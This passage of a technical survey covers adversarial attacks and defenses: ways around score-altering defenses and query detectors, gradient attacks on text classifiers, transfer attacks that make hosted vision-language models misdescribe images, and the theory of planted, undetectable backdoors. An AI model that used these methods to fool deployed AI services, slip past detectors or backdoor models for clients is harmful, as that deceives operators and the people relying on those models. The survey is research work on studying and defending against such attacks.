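A service can compute the noise from the image itself, so that the same image always gets the same answer and the attacker gains nothing by averaging repeated queries. The attacker can respond by averaging over near-copies that differ in a few pixels. The service can instead add the noise to the image before classification, which also disturbs label-only attacks but makes the model less accurate. In *Dashed Line Defense*, Fu, Guo and Luo (2026) measured this loss on images that RegNet-Y, an ImageNet classifier, had classified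 correctly. Input noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 made it misclassify 4.3% of them without any attack.

### Scores that lead the search astray

The defense by Chen and colleagues, called AAA after the title of their paper, adds no noise. It exploits the rule that Square Attack and similar methods follow, which is to keep a change if the correct class's lead shrinks. Let $l$ be the true lead, measured in logits. The simpler version of AAA divides the possible leads into intervals of length $\tau$ and reverses the scale inside each one:

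$$l' = 2\tau\lfloor l/\tau\rfloor+\tau-l$$

The service then looks for logits that have the lead $l'$ and give a realistic confidence for the top class. With $\tau=6$, the reported lead changes as follows.

| True lead | 8.0 | 6.1 | 5.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported lead | 10.0 | 11.9 | 0.1 | 3.0 | 5.9 |

An attacker who reaches a true lead of 5.9 sees a reported lead of 0.1 and seems close to success. Reducing the true lead further then makes the reported lead rise, so the search stalls.

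After 2,500 queries of Square Attack on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, accuracy was 0.09% for an undefended network, 67.44% for an adversarially trained network and 80.59% for a network with AAA. AAA did not reduce accuracy on clean images, and it made the confidence scores slightly more reliable. But unlike the adversarially trained network, the network behind AAA has no robustness of its own, so anyone who obtains the weights can ignore the altered scores. Chen and colleagues say that AAA does not protect against white-box, transfer or label-only attacks, and that it would inflate accuracy under AutoAttack.

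An attacker who suspects the reversal can look for higher reported leads instead of lower ones. In a test with only 100 queries, this reduced accuracy from 81.36% to 57.31%. Chen and colleagues therefore designed a second version, in which the reported lead rises and falls along a sine curve. This version kept 76.41% accuracy against the reversed search and 76.69% against a search in both directions.

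Fu and colleagues got past both versions by changing direction whenever the search stalls. In the example above, an attacker who starts at a true lead of 8.0 raises the reported lead until it peaks near 12, then lowers it, which moves the true lead across the boundary to 5.9. Raising the reported lead again brings the true lead down to zero. With 2,500 queries at a budget of 0.05, this attack reduced RegNet-Y's accuracy from 79.9% to 17.5% with the simple version of AAA, and from 61.7% to 41.5% with the sine version.

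Their replacement, the Dashed Line Defense, splits each interval into bands. As the true lead falls, the reported lead falls in some narrow bands and rises in the bands between them. Fu and colleagues prove that an ordinary search almost never succeeds against a randomized version if each step changes the lead only slightly. In practice, Square Attack still fooled RegNet-Y on about 24% of images, probably because its steps are large or some images start with a small lead.

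The most effective attack tried on the new defense sometimes accepts a worse candidate at random. It reduced accuracy to 66.3%. On an undefended RegNet-Y, the same attack reduced accuracy only to 61.5%, while plain Square Attack reduced it to 3.1%. The attack is therefore too weak for the 66.3% result to show that the defense is strong.

A better attack would undo the alteration. Let $r$ be the reported lead, counted from the start of its interval, and let $h$ be the defense's second parameter, set to 0.3. The bands of one kind always give values of $r$ above $h\tau$ and those of the other kind values below it. Solving the defense's two formulas for the true lead, also counted from the start of the interval, gives

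$$l = \begin{cases}\dfrac{r-h\tau}{1-h} & \text{if } r\ge h\tau\\[2ex] \dfrac{h\tau-r}{h} & \text{if } r<h\tau\end{cases}$$

With $\tau=6$, a true lead of 4.0 appears as either 4.6 or 0.6, and the formula turns both back into 4.0. An attacker who knows the two parameters could therefore run Square Attack as if the defense were absent. Fu and colleagues compare four search rules, none of which undoes the defense this way. The defender could keep the parameters secret, but an attacker might estimate them by observing where the reported lead jumps along a line of similar images.

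These defenses don't change the predicted label, so they don't affect label-only attacks. A service that alters its scores is therefore at best as hard to attack as one that returns only labels. With 1,000 queries, HopSkipJump came close to a perturbation budget of 0.05 on an undefended ImageNet network, and Fu and colleagues allowed 2,500 queries at that budget. Altering the scores is worthwhile only if customers can still use them.

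### Gradient Confusion

Javeri and colleagues choose the alteration separately for each image. Their Gradient Confusion Defense uses the model's own derivatives to find scores whose apparent gradient points away from the true one. Let $f(x)$ be the top class's probability minus the runner-up's, $\tilde f(x)$ the same difference in the scores the service returns, and $p$ and $\tilde p$ the two lists of probabilities. The defense looks for the list that solves

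$$\min_{\tilde p}\ \nabla_x f(x)\cdot\nabla_x \tilde f(x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|p-\tilde p\|_1\le 0.5$$

and restores the original top class if the solution has changed it. The norm here is the sum of the absolute changes. Solving the problem exactly is too hard, so Javeri and colleagues assume that the altered logits respond to changes in the image as the original ones do. Two functions can have similar values and very different slopes, so this may not hold.

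The defense reduced Square Attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 from 99.38% to 30.71% at an infinity-norm budget of 0.05 and 1,000 queries. Accuracy stayed the same, but the scores changed a lot. On ImageNet, the absolute changes summed to 0.58 on average, above the intended limit, perhaps because of the corrections the defense makes after solving the problem. This means that an average of 29 percentage points of probability moved from some classes to others, about twice as much as with AAA.

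Javeri and colleagues then tried two adaptive attacks on a vision transformer. One averages ten answers per image, as EOT does. The other, Pendulum, reverses direction when it stops making progress. The table compares their success rates on ImageNet with those of ordinary Square Attack on the same network.

| Defense | Square Attack | With averaging | Pendulum |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAA, sine version | 26.74% | 21.94% | 40.53% |
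| Gradient Confusion | 33.83% | 24.04% | 30.12% |

The paper does not state the norm for the adaptive attacks, and the first column is based on the assumption that it was the infinity norm. Under the 2-norm, ordinary Square Attack succeeded on only 12.38% of images against Gradient Confusion. Averaging is very unlikely to have doubled that rate, because the defense always gives the same answer to the same image, so nine of every ten queries are wasted.

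Javeri and colleagues' main argument for Gradient Confusion is that averaging removes random error, but ten identical wrong answers still average to the same wrong answer. This is correct for repeated queries, and random logit scaling, a defense that multiplies the logits by a random factor, did worse under averaging, with a success rate of 36.19%. But the argument covers only one way an attacker can adapt. Both adaptive attacks did worse against Gradient Confusion than the ordinary attack, so they were poor tests of it, and Javeri and colleagues ran no label-only attack.

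Their own measurements suggest that the defense does not hide the true gradient very well. On ten CIFAR-10 images, the average angle between the apparent and the true direction stayed around 25 to 28 degrees. A step that is 28 degrees off still has 88% of the effect of a perfect one ($\cos 28° = 0.88$). For small random steps, the apparent change in the lead has the wrong sign about 16% of the time ($28/180$). Errors that rare don't seem enough to explain why the attack failed on more than two thirds of the images.

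The query counts suggest that Square Attack also fails because it gets stuck. Successful attacks took 11 queries on average, compared with 112 without the defense, so most attacks succeeded almost at once or not at all. Square Attack keeps a single best candidate, and if the service reports a misleadingly low lead for that candidate, the attack may reject every real improvement afterward. An easy test would be to restart the attack every 50 queries.

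Javeri and colleagues also prove that the defense raises an upper limit on the remaining error of attacks that estimate gradients. This doesn't prove that the defense slows those attacks, as they claim, because an attack's error can be far below the limit. Fu and colleagues make the same objection to an earlier analysis of input noise.

### Detecting similar queries

All the attacks so far submit many variations on one image, which a service can notice. *Blacklight* (2020) computes a short fingerprint of every image it receives, designed so that nearly identical images have similar fingerprints, and compares it with earlier ones. The attacks needed several thousand queries to succeed, but Blacklight often detected them after a handful. In simulations where attackers learned the exact gradient from every query, it detected all the attacks that imitated Carlini and Wagner's method and 81% of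 those that imitated PGD, which may have been harder to detect because PGD moves in larger steps.

In 2023, Feng and colleagues introduced attacks that adapt to such detectors. Broadly, the attacker first uses some queries to learn how different two images must be to avoid a match, then keeps later queries at least that far apart. This rules out estimating gradients from tiny changes to an image, but estimates that average over a wide region still work, as do attacks that take large steps. A detector that rejects matching queries helps the attacker, because each rejection reveals information about the threshold. A service that silently recorded matches and closed the account a week later would reveal less.

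Some attacks leave little to detect. The ensemble attack on Google's service, for example, needed only a few queries per image because most of its computation ran on the attacker's own computer.

A service's operator may care more about what queries contain than how similar they are. Flagged queries can get an account suspended, so Debenedetti and colleagues count only those rather than all queries. The two measures favor different attacks, even in the simple task of finding the decision boundary on a line between an accepted and a flagged image. The table shows three ways to locate it to within about a thousandth of the line's length.

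| Method | Total queries | Flagged queries |
|---|---|---|
| Binary search | 10 | about 5 |
| Large steps from the accepted side until one is flagged, then small steps within the last interval | up to 64 | 2 |
| Small steps from the accepted side | up to 1,000 | 1 |

The attacks of Debenedetti and colleagues make this kind of trade, but the extra queries could alert a detector like Blacklight. A service that uses both kinds of monitoring is therefore harder to attack than one that uses either alone. Debenedetti and colleagues left open the problem of finding attacks that work well under realistic costs.

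### Secrecy or training?

A black-box attack may fail because the model is secret or because the model is robust. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) compared thirteen black-box attacks on two ResNet-50 networks, one with ordinary training and one with adversarial training, using 5,000 ImageNet images and a budget of 4/255. Square Attack succeeded on 79.04% of images against the ordinary network and 16.06% against the adversarially trained one. The success rate of BASES, the ensemble attack used on Google's service, dropped from 81.08% to 2.83%.

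Both networks were equally secret, so the difference comes from training. Comparing these results with those of AutoAttack, which uses the weights, measures the effect of secrecy. The table shows success rates on four adversarially trained networks. The last, Swin-L, is a much larger network trained with extensive data augmentation.

| Network | BASES | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
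| ResNet-18 | 2.36% | 20.58% | 50.53% |
| ResNet-50 | 2.83% | 16.05% | 43.84% |
| WideResNet-50 | 2.35% | 15.09% | 42.87% |
| Swin-L | 1.26% | 8.65% | 25.98% |

Square Attack failed on about 84% of images with the adversarially trained ResNet-50. AutoAttack found adversarial examples for about a third of these images (28% of the total), so secrecy explains those failures. AutoAttack also failed on the rest (56% of the total), which is better evidence of robustness, although it may have missed some adversarial examples too.

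An attacker who can't see inside a model can partly make up for it by sending more queries. With up to a million queries per image, Square Attack nearly matched the best white-box attack on the digit-recognition network from Mądry's group. In a test by Djilani and colleagues, doubling the number of queries raised the success rate of TREMBA, which combines substitute models with queries, from 32.67% to 37.79% against a robust network, though they describe the effect of doubling as negligible.

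Some of the protection came from the attackers' choice of substitutes. The first comparison used ordinarily trained substitutes, whose gradients pointed in quite different directions from those of adversarially trained targets. When Djilani and colleagues gave BASES adversarially trained substitutes, its success rate against Swin-L rose from 1.26% to 12.55%, higher than Square Attack's. One of the new substitutes was a smaller network of the same type as the target, from the same research group, so an attacker who knows less about the target might do worse. Against the ordinary ResNet-50, adversarially trained substitutes cut BASES's success rate from 81.08% to 17.94%. An attacker therefore benefits from knowing how a company trained its model, even without the weights.

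## 2017–2026: text inputs and hosted vision-language models

An attacker can't change a word by a small amount, as they can a pixel's value. A text classifier therefore lacks a usable input gradient even when the attacker has the weights and the model has no added defense. Hosted vision-language models accept images, which can be changed gradually, but the company keeps the weights secret and the model returns sentences instead of scores. Attackers got around both obstacles by working with embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words and images inside a model.

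### Words and the lookup table

A language model splits text into tokens, which can be characters, words or pieces of words, and uses each token's number to look up its embedding in a table. The lookup has no derivative, since token 501 may have nothing to do with token 502. Everything after the lookup is an ordinary network, so backpropagation produces a gradient for the embedding. But an embedding moved along that gradient almost never matches an entry in the table, so the attacker can't produce it by typing text.

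The lookup can also be written as a sum. Let $x$ be a list with a 1 at the token's number and 0 everywhere else, called a one-hot vector, and let $e_j$ be the embedding of token $j$. The model then receives $e=\sum_j x_j e_j$, which has a derivative with respect to every entry of $x$, including the entries for tokens that are not in the text:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_b} = e_b\cdot\nabla_e L$$

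Norms are also a poor way to limit changes to text. A character-level attack can limit the number of edits, but Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021) point out in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* that inserting the single word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning.

### Scoring substitutions

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, use these derivatives to estimate how much the loss would change if token $b$ replaced token $a$:

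$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_b}-\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_a} = (e_b-e_a)\cdot\nabla_e L$$

The attack scores every character swap at every position with one forward and one backward pass. With an alphabet of 70 characters, a text of 200 characters has 13,800 single swaps, and testing them directly would take a forward pass for each. To make several changes, the attack keeps a few promising versions of the text and makes a further change to each.

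The same score works for whole words, and *OutFlip* (2021) gives the formula. One example from Ebrahimi and colleagues is a scathing review that calls *Enigma* a good name for such an obtuse movie. Suppose each embedding has only two values, "good" has the embedding (1.0, 0.5), and the gradient at that position is (0.6, −0.2).

| Word | Embedding | Embedding times gradient | Estimated change in loss | Cosine similarity to "good" |
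|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | (1.0, 0.5) | 0.50 | 0 | 1.00 |
| fine | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.36 | −0.14 | 0.98 |
| terrific | (1.8, 0.4) | 1.00 | +0.50 | 0.97 |
| hilarious | (1.5, −1.5) | 1.20 | +0.70 | 0.32 |

"Hilarious" has the highest score, but the attack allows only words with a similarity above 0.8 and the same part of speech, so it picks "terrific". If the loss was 0.5 before the swap, the classifier gave "negative" a probability of 61%. The estimated loss after the swap is 1.0, which lowers the probability to 37% and would flip the label. This estimate assumes the loss is linear between the two embeddings, so the attacker still has to run the classifier on the new sentence. In the real example, this swap did fool the classifier.

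The targets were small networks by today's standards. One was a character-level classifier that sorts news articles into four topics. The attack could change up to 10% of an article's characters, and it succeeded on more than 90% of articles even when success required the classifier to be at least 90% confident in the wrong topic. Changing "mood" to "mooP" in an article about Soweto made the classifier label it science and technology instead of world news.

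Adversarial training with such swaps cut the attack's success rate from 98.16% to 69.32%. Training with noise added to the embeddings cut it only to 87.43%, probably because the network learned to resist embeddings that match no text.

Word swaps did much worse. Under the strict rules, Ebrahimi and colleagues found only 41 adversarial examples with one or two swaps, 2% of the movie reviews that the classifier had classified correctly. Unusually, an attacker could check every candidate here, since a 20-word sentence with ten permitted replacements per word has 200 single swaps and 19,000 double swaps. They don't report doing this, so it is unclear how many examples they missed by relying on the scores.

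### A distribution over words

Guo and colleagues change all the words at once. They give every vocabulary word a weight $\Theta_{ij}$ at every position $i$ in the text, and a softmax turns the weights into probabilities $\pi_{ij}$. The model then receives an average of the embeddings:

$$e(\pi_i)=\sum_j \pi_{ij}\,e_j$$

With 60% "good" and 40% "terrific", the average in the example above is (1.32, 0.46). The weights can change gradually, so ordinary gradient descent works. But the model might misread this blend and still read both words correctly. The attack therefore adds random noise $g_{ij}$ to each weight and divides by a temperature $T$:

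$$\tilde\pi_{ij}=\frac{\exp\big((\Theta_{ij}+g_{ij})/T\big)}{\sum_v \exp\big((\Theta_{iv}+g_{iv})/T\big)}$$

Because the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, each word has the highest noisy weight with probability exactly $\pi_{ij}$. A low temperature then gives that word nearly all of the total weight. If two words have noisy weights of 1.0 and 0.5, they receive 62% and 38% of the total at $T=1$, but 99.3% and 0.7% at $T=0.1$. The model's input is then close to real text, but the gradient still exists. Unlike BPDA, the attack uses the smooth version in both the forward and the backward pass, and tests real words only at the end. *Greedy Attack and Gumbel Attack* (2018) had already used this kind of noise to attack models with discrete inputs.

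Two penalties keep the text fluent and close to the original in meaning. The attacker then draws complete texts from the probabilities until one fools the model. The attack reduced the accuracy of BERT, a widely used language model of the time, from 95.1% to 2.5% on the same news topics. An earlier attack, which queried the model to choose replacement words, had reduced it to 10.6%. But another model measured the similarity in meaning, so the result doesn't show that a reader would still choose the original topic. Ebrahimi and colleagues had asked people to classify articles altered by their own attack, and median accuracy fell only from 87.49% to 85.71%.

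The attacker can also submit the sampled texts to a different model, which only needs to return a label. *Character-level White-Box Adversarial Attacks against Transformers via Attachable Subwords Substitution* (2022) later applied the relaxation to pieces of words. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues reported in *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025) that adaptive attacks defeated twelve published defenses for current language models.

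### Matching images on public encoders

The encoder of a vision-language model turns an image into embeddings. The encoders behind GPT, Claude and Gemini are secret, but many others are public and can serve as substitutes. The most common substitutes are versions of CLIP, which learned to give an image and its caption similar embeddings.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, introduced M-Attack, which makes a model describe one photograph as if it were another. With $x$ for the original, $x_t$ for the target photograph and $f_1,\dots,f_m$ for the public encoders, the attack solves

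$$\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\cos\big(f_j(c(x')),\,f_j(c'(x_t))\big)$$

Here $f_j$ returns a single embedding of its whole input, and $c$ and $c'$ are random crops, redrawn at each of 300 steps. Each crop covers between half and all of the image and is enlarged to full size.

Without cropping, the adversarial image came closest to the target on the public encoders but fooled the hosted models least often, because the attack had overfitted to the public encoders. With cropping, many parts of the image had to resemble the target, which left recognizable shapes in the perturbation instead of nearly uniform noise. Cropping the original image mattered most, while cropping the target added little. Rotating or shifting the image also helped, but changing its colors did not.

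Using several encoders prevents another kind of overfitting. These encoders divide an image into a grid of square patches, and Li and colleagues combined three with patches 14, 16 and 32 pixels wide. Small patches produced finer detail in the perturbation, and large ones produced a clearer overall shape. In *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026) later found that using one encoder instead of three reduced M-Attack's success rate from 23.4% to 2.0% on GPT-5.4 and from 49.2% to 1.0% on Claude Opus 4.6.

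### Reducing the noise in the gradient

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, found that M-Attack's gradients at successive steps were almost perpendicular, even though the crops overlapped heavily. Shifting a crop slightly changes which pixels fall into each patch, and this changes the whole gradient. Their M-Attack-V2 averages the gradients of ten crops per step, much as EOT averages over a defense's random choices. If one crop's gradient has variance $\sigma^2$ and the errors of different crops have an average correlation of $\bar\rho$, then for $K$ crops

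$$\mathrm{Var} \le \frac{\sigma^2}{K}+\frac{K-1}{K}\,\bar\rho\,\sigma^2$$

The second term is noise that more crops cannot remove, because $\bar\rho$ measures the correlation between errors. Zhao and colleagues instead interpret it as the useful direction that the crops share. V2 also crops the target less severely, adds two similar photographs as extra targets, and uses four encoders.

FRA-Attack (Yuan and colleagues) filters the gradient instead. It splits the gradient into spatial frequencies and multiplies each component by $(1-d)^{1.5}$, where $d$ runs from 0 for the lowest frequency to 1 for the highest. A component at $d = 0.5$ keeps 35% of its strength, and one at $d = 0.9$ keeps 3%. The rationale is that fine detail in a gradient is mostly specific to one encoder. The attack also matches details of individual patches, not just the summary embedding. Removing the filter lowered success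 from 44.5% to 39.0% on GPT-5.4 but raised it from 50.8% to 53.1% on Gemini 3 Flash, so the filter's benefit depends on the target.

### How the papers counted success

In all three papers, the hosted model describes both the adversarial image and the target photograph, and a language model scores how similar the descriptions are. The attack counts as successful if the score is above a threshold. The perturbation budget is 16/255 throughout. V2 first appeared in February 2026, but its figures here come from a later revision that includes models released in September.

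| Tested by | Judge and threshold | Hosted model | M-Attack | Newer attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, 100 images | GPT-4o, 0.3 | GPT-4o | 95% | |
| | | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 29% | |
| | | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 78% | |
| Yuan and colleagues, 1,000 images | GPT-4o, 0.5 | GPT-5.4 | 23.4% | 44.5% (FRA-Attack) |
| | | Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.2% | 76.8% (FRA-Attack) |
| | | Gemini 3 Flash | 26.8% | 50.8% (FRA-Attack) |
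| Zhao and colleagues, 100 images | GPT-6.1 Sol, 0.3 | GPT-6 Astra | 40% | 60% (V2) |
| | | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 85% | 97% (V2) |
| | | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88% | 95% (V2) |

A pair of descriptions that scores 0.4 counts as a success in two of the papers and a failure in the third, so success rates are comparable only within the same paper. Yuan and colleagues also ran V2 on their targets, and it reached 37.9%, 64.5% and 47.5%. They left out V2's extra target photographs, which may explain part of FRA-Attack's lead.

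The lower threshold is lenient. Li and colleagues also labeled each target with keywords, such as "kid, eating, cake", and had GPT-4o look for them in the descriptions. Of GPT-4o's descriptions, 82% matched at least one keyword, 54% about half or more, and 13% all of them. The success rate was 95%, so at least 13 of the 100 images counted as successes without matching any keyword. Still, the judge rarely gives false positives, since an older attack that barely works scored at most 2%.

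GPT-6.1 Sol was also one of Zhao and colleagues' targets, so it graded its own descriptions. V2's success rate was 61% on it and 60% on GPT-6 Astra, which gives no sign of a large bias. The variation between runs is a bigger concern. For what appears to be the same setting, V2's success rate on the smaller GPT-6 Luna is 76% in one table and 58% in another. On 1,000 images, its rate on GPT-6 Astra fell to 53%.

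The budget of 16/255 is also large. In a test by Zhao and colleagues, people recognized 42% of the images altered at that budget and mistook only 2% of clean images for altered ones. At 8/255, people recognized 27.4% of altered images, and V2 still succeeded on 44% of images against GPT-6 Astra. At 4/255, V2's success rate against the same model was 13%.

### Differences between providers

In 2025, M-Attack fooled OpenAI's models most easily and Anthropic's least. In both 2026 papers, Anthropic's models were easier to fool than OpenAI's. The companies don't publish how their encoders work, so the reason is unknown. Extra reasoning made little difference. FRA-Attack succeeded on 46.1% of images against GPT-5.4 with reasoning turned on and 44.5% without. OpenAI's o3 sometimes zoomed in on a suspicious area of the image and still described the target.

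Purification helped more, at least against an attack that did not account for it. Zhao and colleagues cleaned V2's images with DiffPure before sending them to older models. After light cleaning, the attack still succeeded 72% of the time on GPT-4o, 20% on Claude 3.7 and 56% on Gemini 2.5. Heavy cleaning reduced success rates to at most 8%, but it comes close to generating a new image.

A low transfer rate is weak evidence that a hosted model is robust. M-Attack succeeded on 24% of images against GPT-6 Luna and V2 succeeded on 76% in the same comparison, so a weak search caused many of M-Attack's failures. Adding two public encoders of other types raised V2's success rate on GPT-6 Astra from 60% to 73%. The model may be robust on the remaining images, or its encoder may differ from the public ones. The companies could find out by running the same attack with the gradients of their own encoders.

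## Whether computational hardness could hide adversarial examples

The defenses described so far made adversarial examples harder to find, but in most cases attackers then found a more efficient way to search for them. Cryptography can hide information more securely. Anyone with unlimited computing power can break an encryption method that uses a short key for a long message, but attackers with real computers can't break a good one. If a defense could hide adversarial examples equally well, they would still exist, but attackers couldn't find them.

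Theorists ask whether a classifier can have adversarial examples that no efficient attacker can find. An attacker is efficient if the attack's running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size.

### Signed inputs

Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019) proved in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* that computational hardness can hide adversarial examples for at least some tasks. Their proof uses digital signatures. The holder of a secret signing key can compute a signature, a short string valid for one particular message. Anyone can check the signature with a public verification key, but producing a valid signature for a new message without the signing key is computationally infeasible.

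The construction starts from any classifier $h$ that has adversarial examples.

1. For each input $x$, the source of the data generates a fresh pair of keys and signs $x$.
2. The source encodes the verification key with an error-correcting code, which adds enough redundancy to recover the key even if many bits change.
3. The new classifier receives $x$, the signature and the encoded key. If the signature is valid, it outputs $h(x)$. Otherwise it rejects the input, which counts as a failed attack.

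The perturbation budget here is the number of bits the attacker may change. Changing only the signature doesn't help, because $h(x)$ stays the same. Changing $x$ requires a new signature, which the attacker can't forge. The attacker could generate a new key pair and sign the altered input with it, but replacing the encoded key would exceed the budget.

Suppose that changing 20 bits of $x$ fools $h$, that signatures have 256 bits, and that the code can correct 1,000 wrong bits. Then an adversarial example exists within 276 changed bits: the altered $x$ with its valid signature. But finding that signature by trial and error could take $2^{256}$ attempts. Even an efficient attacker who can change 1,000 bits has almost no chance of causing an error on an input that $h$ classifies correctly.

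Access to the weights doesn't help the attacker, because the classifier contains no secrets. BPDA doesn't help either. It would replace the signature check, which has no useful derivative, with a differentiable stand-in, but a stand-in that showed the attacker which bits to change would itself be a way to forge signatures.

The task is artificial because an honest source has signed the data. The classifier itself is as fragile as before, and the protection comes from checking that nobody has altered the input. A photograph from an unknown camera has no signature to check. If cameras did sign their images, the check would reject an image after harmless compression, and it would accept a signed photograph of an object that was altered before the picture was taken.

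Garg and colleagues also built a version that never rejects an input, but this version is further from any practical task. The correct label is 1 if the input contains a valid signature and 0 if it doesn't. The input holds many copies of the signature, so an attacker can't turn a 1 into a 0 by spoiling a few of them. Turning a 0 into a 1 requires forging a signature. An attacker with unlimited computing power could always do this, and so could fool the classifier on half of all inputs.

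### Hiding needs a hard problem

An attacker can check a candidate adversarial example quickly by running the model and measuring how much the input was changed. Problems whose solutions are easy to check form the class NP, and computer scientists believe, but have not proved, that some of them cannot be solved efficiently (that is, that P does not equal NP). Garg and colleagues showed that if efficient attackers do noticeably worse than computationally unlimited ones on a task whose data are easy to generate, then some problems in NP are hard even in typical cases. A proof, without assumptions, that a classifier for such a task hides its adversarial examples from efficient attackers would therefore also prove that P does not equal NP.

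For some data, computational hardness can't hide adversarial examples. *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* (2018) studied inputs whose values are all statistically independent, again measuring the budget by how many values change. It gave an efficient attack that needs to change only a small share of the values when inputs are large. Neither result settles the matter for photographs, because they don't contain signatures and their neighboring pixels are strongly related.

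### When the defender faces the hard problem

Computational hardness can also prevent a defender from finding a robust classifier. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, listed four possible reasons why all known classifiers were vulnerable: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too much data, finding one takes too much computation, or researchers have not yet found the right algorithm. People recognize images fairly reliably, which is evidence against the first reason.

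They argue against the second by proving that the number of training examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate classifiers. Choosing among $2^{1000}$ candidates takes about 100 times as many examples as choosing among $2^{10}$. But the method in the proof compares all the candidates, which no computer could do for $2^{1000}$ of them.

They then constructed a task for which the third reason holds. The data look like high-dimensional random noise except in a few hidden directions, where the two classes are far apart. A classifier that used those directions would stay accurate under large changes to the input. A linear classifier is easy to train and accurate on unaltered data, but small changes to the input can make it misclassify.

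The proof that no efficient method can find a robust classifier covers only methods that learn from averages over the data, including gradient descent, which trains neural networks. The number of averages these methods need grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, even if each average is extremely precise. The proof does not cover other methods, such as nearest-neighbor classification. In *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*, Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018) later constructed a task that is hard for every efficient method, under a standard cryptographic assumption.

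Garg and colleagues combined the two kinds of hardness by adding signatures to a task of this type. In the resulting task, every classifier that can be learned efficiently has adversarial examples near almost every input, but efficient attackers cannot find them for one of these classifiers.

If image recognition resembled these tasks, that would explain why adversarial training has stayed far below the accuracy of ordinary networks on clean images. But no theorem shows that image recognition resembles them, and the fourth reason also explains the gap.

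### Planted backdoors

Someone who trains a model for others could deliberately hide adversarial examples in it. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company could build in a backdoor and then sell applicants tiny changes that guarantee approval, such as changing the requested amount by a few cents.

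Their first construction works for any classifier. It runs a signature check alongside the classifier, treating part of each input as a message and the rest as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the check changes the classifier's output. Signatures here mark the attacker's inputs, whereas Garg and colleagues used them to mark honest ones.

In a CIFAR-10 image, for example, a 512-bit signature could replace the lowest bit of 512 color values. About half of those bits would already be right, so roughly 256 values would change by one step out of 255. That is a 2-norm distance of about 0.06, far too small to see. Every image therefore has an adversarial example close by, but nobody without the signing key can make a new one, even after seeing many others.

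A tester who can only query the backdoored model can't distinguish it from the original, and one who has the weights may notice the signature check but still can't find an input on which the two models differ. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) tried the construction on image classification and found that it worked, though the signature check added considerable computation.

The second construction hides the backdoor even from someone who has the weights and the training data. It applies to a simple network whose first layer is random and stays fixed during training:

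$$h(x)=\mathrm{sign}\Big(\sum_i w_i\cos\big(2\pi(g_i\cdot x+b_i)\big)\Big)$$

Training adjusts only the weights $w_i$. An honest trainer draws the vectors $g_i$ at random. A dishonest one draws them so that, for a secret vector $k$, every product $g_i\cdot k$ is close to a whole number plus a half. Since

$$\cos\big(2\pi(a+\tfrac12)\big)=-\cos(2\pi a),$$

adding $k$ to an input reverses every term in the sum, and with it the label. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that telling these vectors from honest ones is as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), on which much modern cryptography relies. The trainer can use exactly the algorithm and data the client asked for and tamper only with the random numbers. But this backdoor is easy to copy, because subtracting an original input from its altered version reveals $k$.

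### What a tester can conclude

Goldwasser and colleagues concluded that if a training method always produces robust classifiers, and a dishonest trainer can add an undetectable backdoor to them, then any efficient test gives the same result for the robust classifier and the backdoored one. A test that told them apart would detect the backdoor. Running attacks is an efficient test, so failed attacks can't prove that a model from an untrusted source is robust.

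The argument is strongest for testers who can only send queries, because the signature construction works with any training method, and weaker for testers who have the weights. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that Goldwasser and colleagues did not examine whether outsiders could find equally good adversarial examples without the key. Outsiders can find them for the network with cosines. An efficient attack that succeeds on the backdoored network should succeed about as often on an honest one, because otherwise it would distinguish the two. A competent attack would therefore show that networks of this kind are not robust.

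Bogdanov and colleagues proved that their backdoor, which works in deep networks, gives its owner an advantage that no efficient outsider can match. However, it produces very different inputs with almost identical outputs, which are not adversarial examples in the sense used here. The network's first layer multiplies the input by a random matrix to produce a shorter vector. In the simplest case, the matrix is a single row of random numbers, and the task is to put a plus or minus sign before each number so that they nearly cancel. With $n$ numbers there are $2^n$ ways to choose the signs, so some sums are almost exactly zero, but finding signs that give such a small sum is believed to be infeasible. A dishonest trainer picks the signs first and then draws random numbers that nearly cancel with those signs.

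Honest networks with such a first layer also have these pairs of inputs, and no efficient algorithm can find them if the usual assumptions about lattices hold. An ordinary network component can therefore make such pairs infeasible to find, even if nobody has added a signature check. No comparable theorem exists for small changes to the inputs of ordinary image classifiers.

Two other papers deal with more common image networks. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) claim to prove that their backdoors are undetectable, but they compare the backdoored model with a copy of the original with added noise. In *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) object that training would not naturally produce such a copy, and they only conjecture that their own method is undetectable.

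These backdoors require control over the weights or the random numbers. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that an attacker who can only supply training examples has less power. If training on labeled examples teaches a model to recognize a secret trigger, a defender with equally many labeled examples can run the same training and learn to recognize the trigger too. The defender still has to obtain examples of the trigger, and the theorem doesn't cover adversarial examples that arise by accident.

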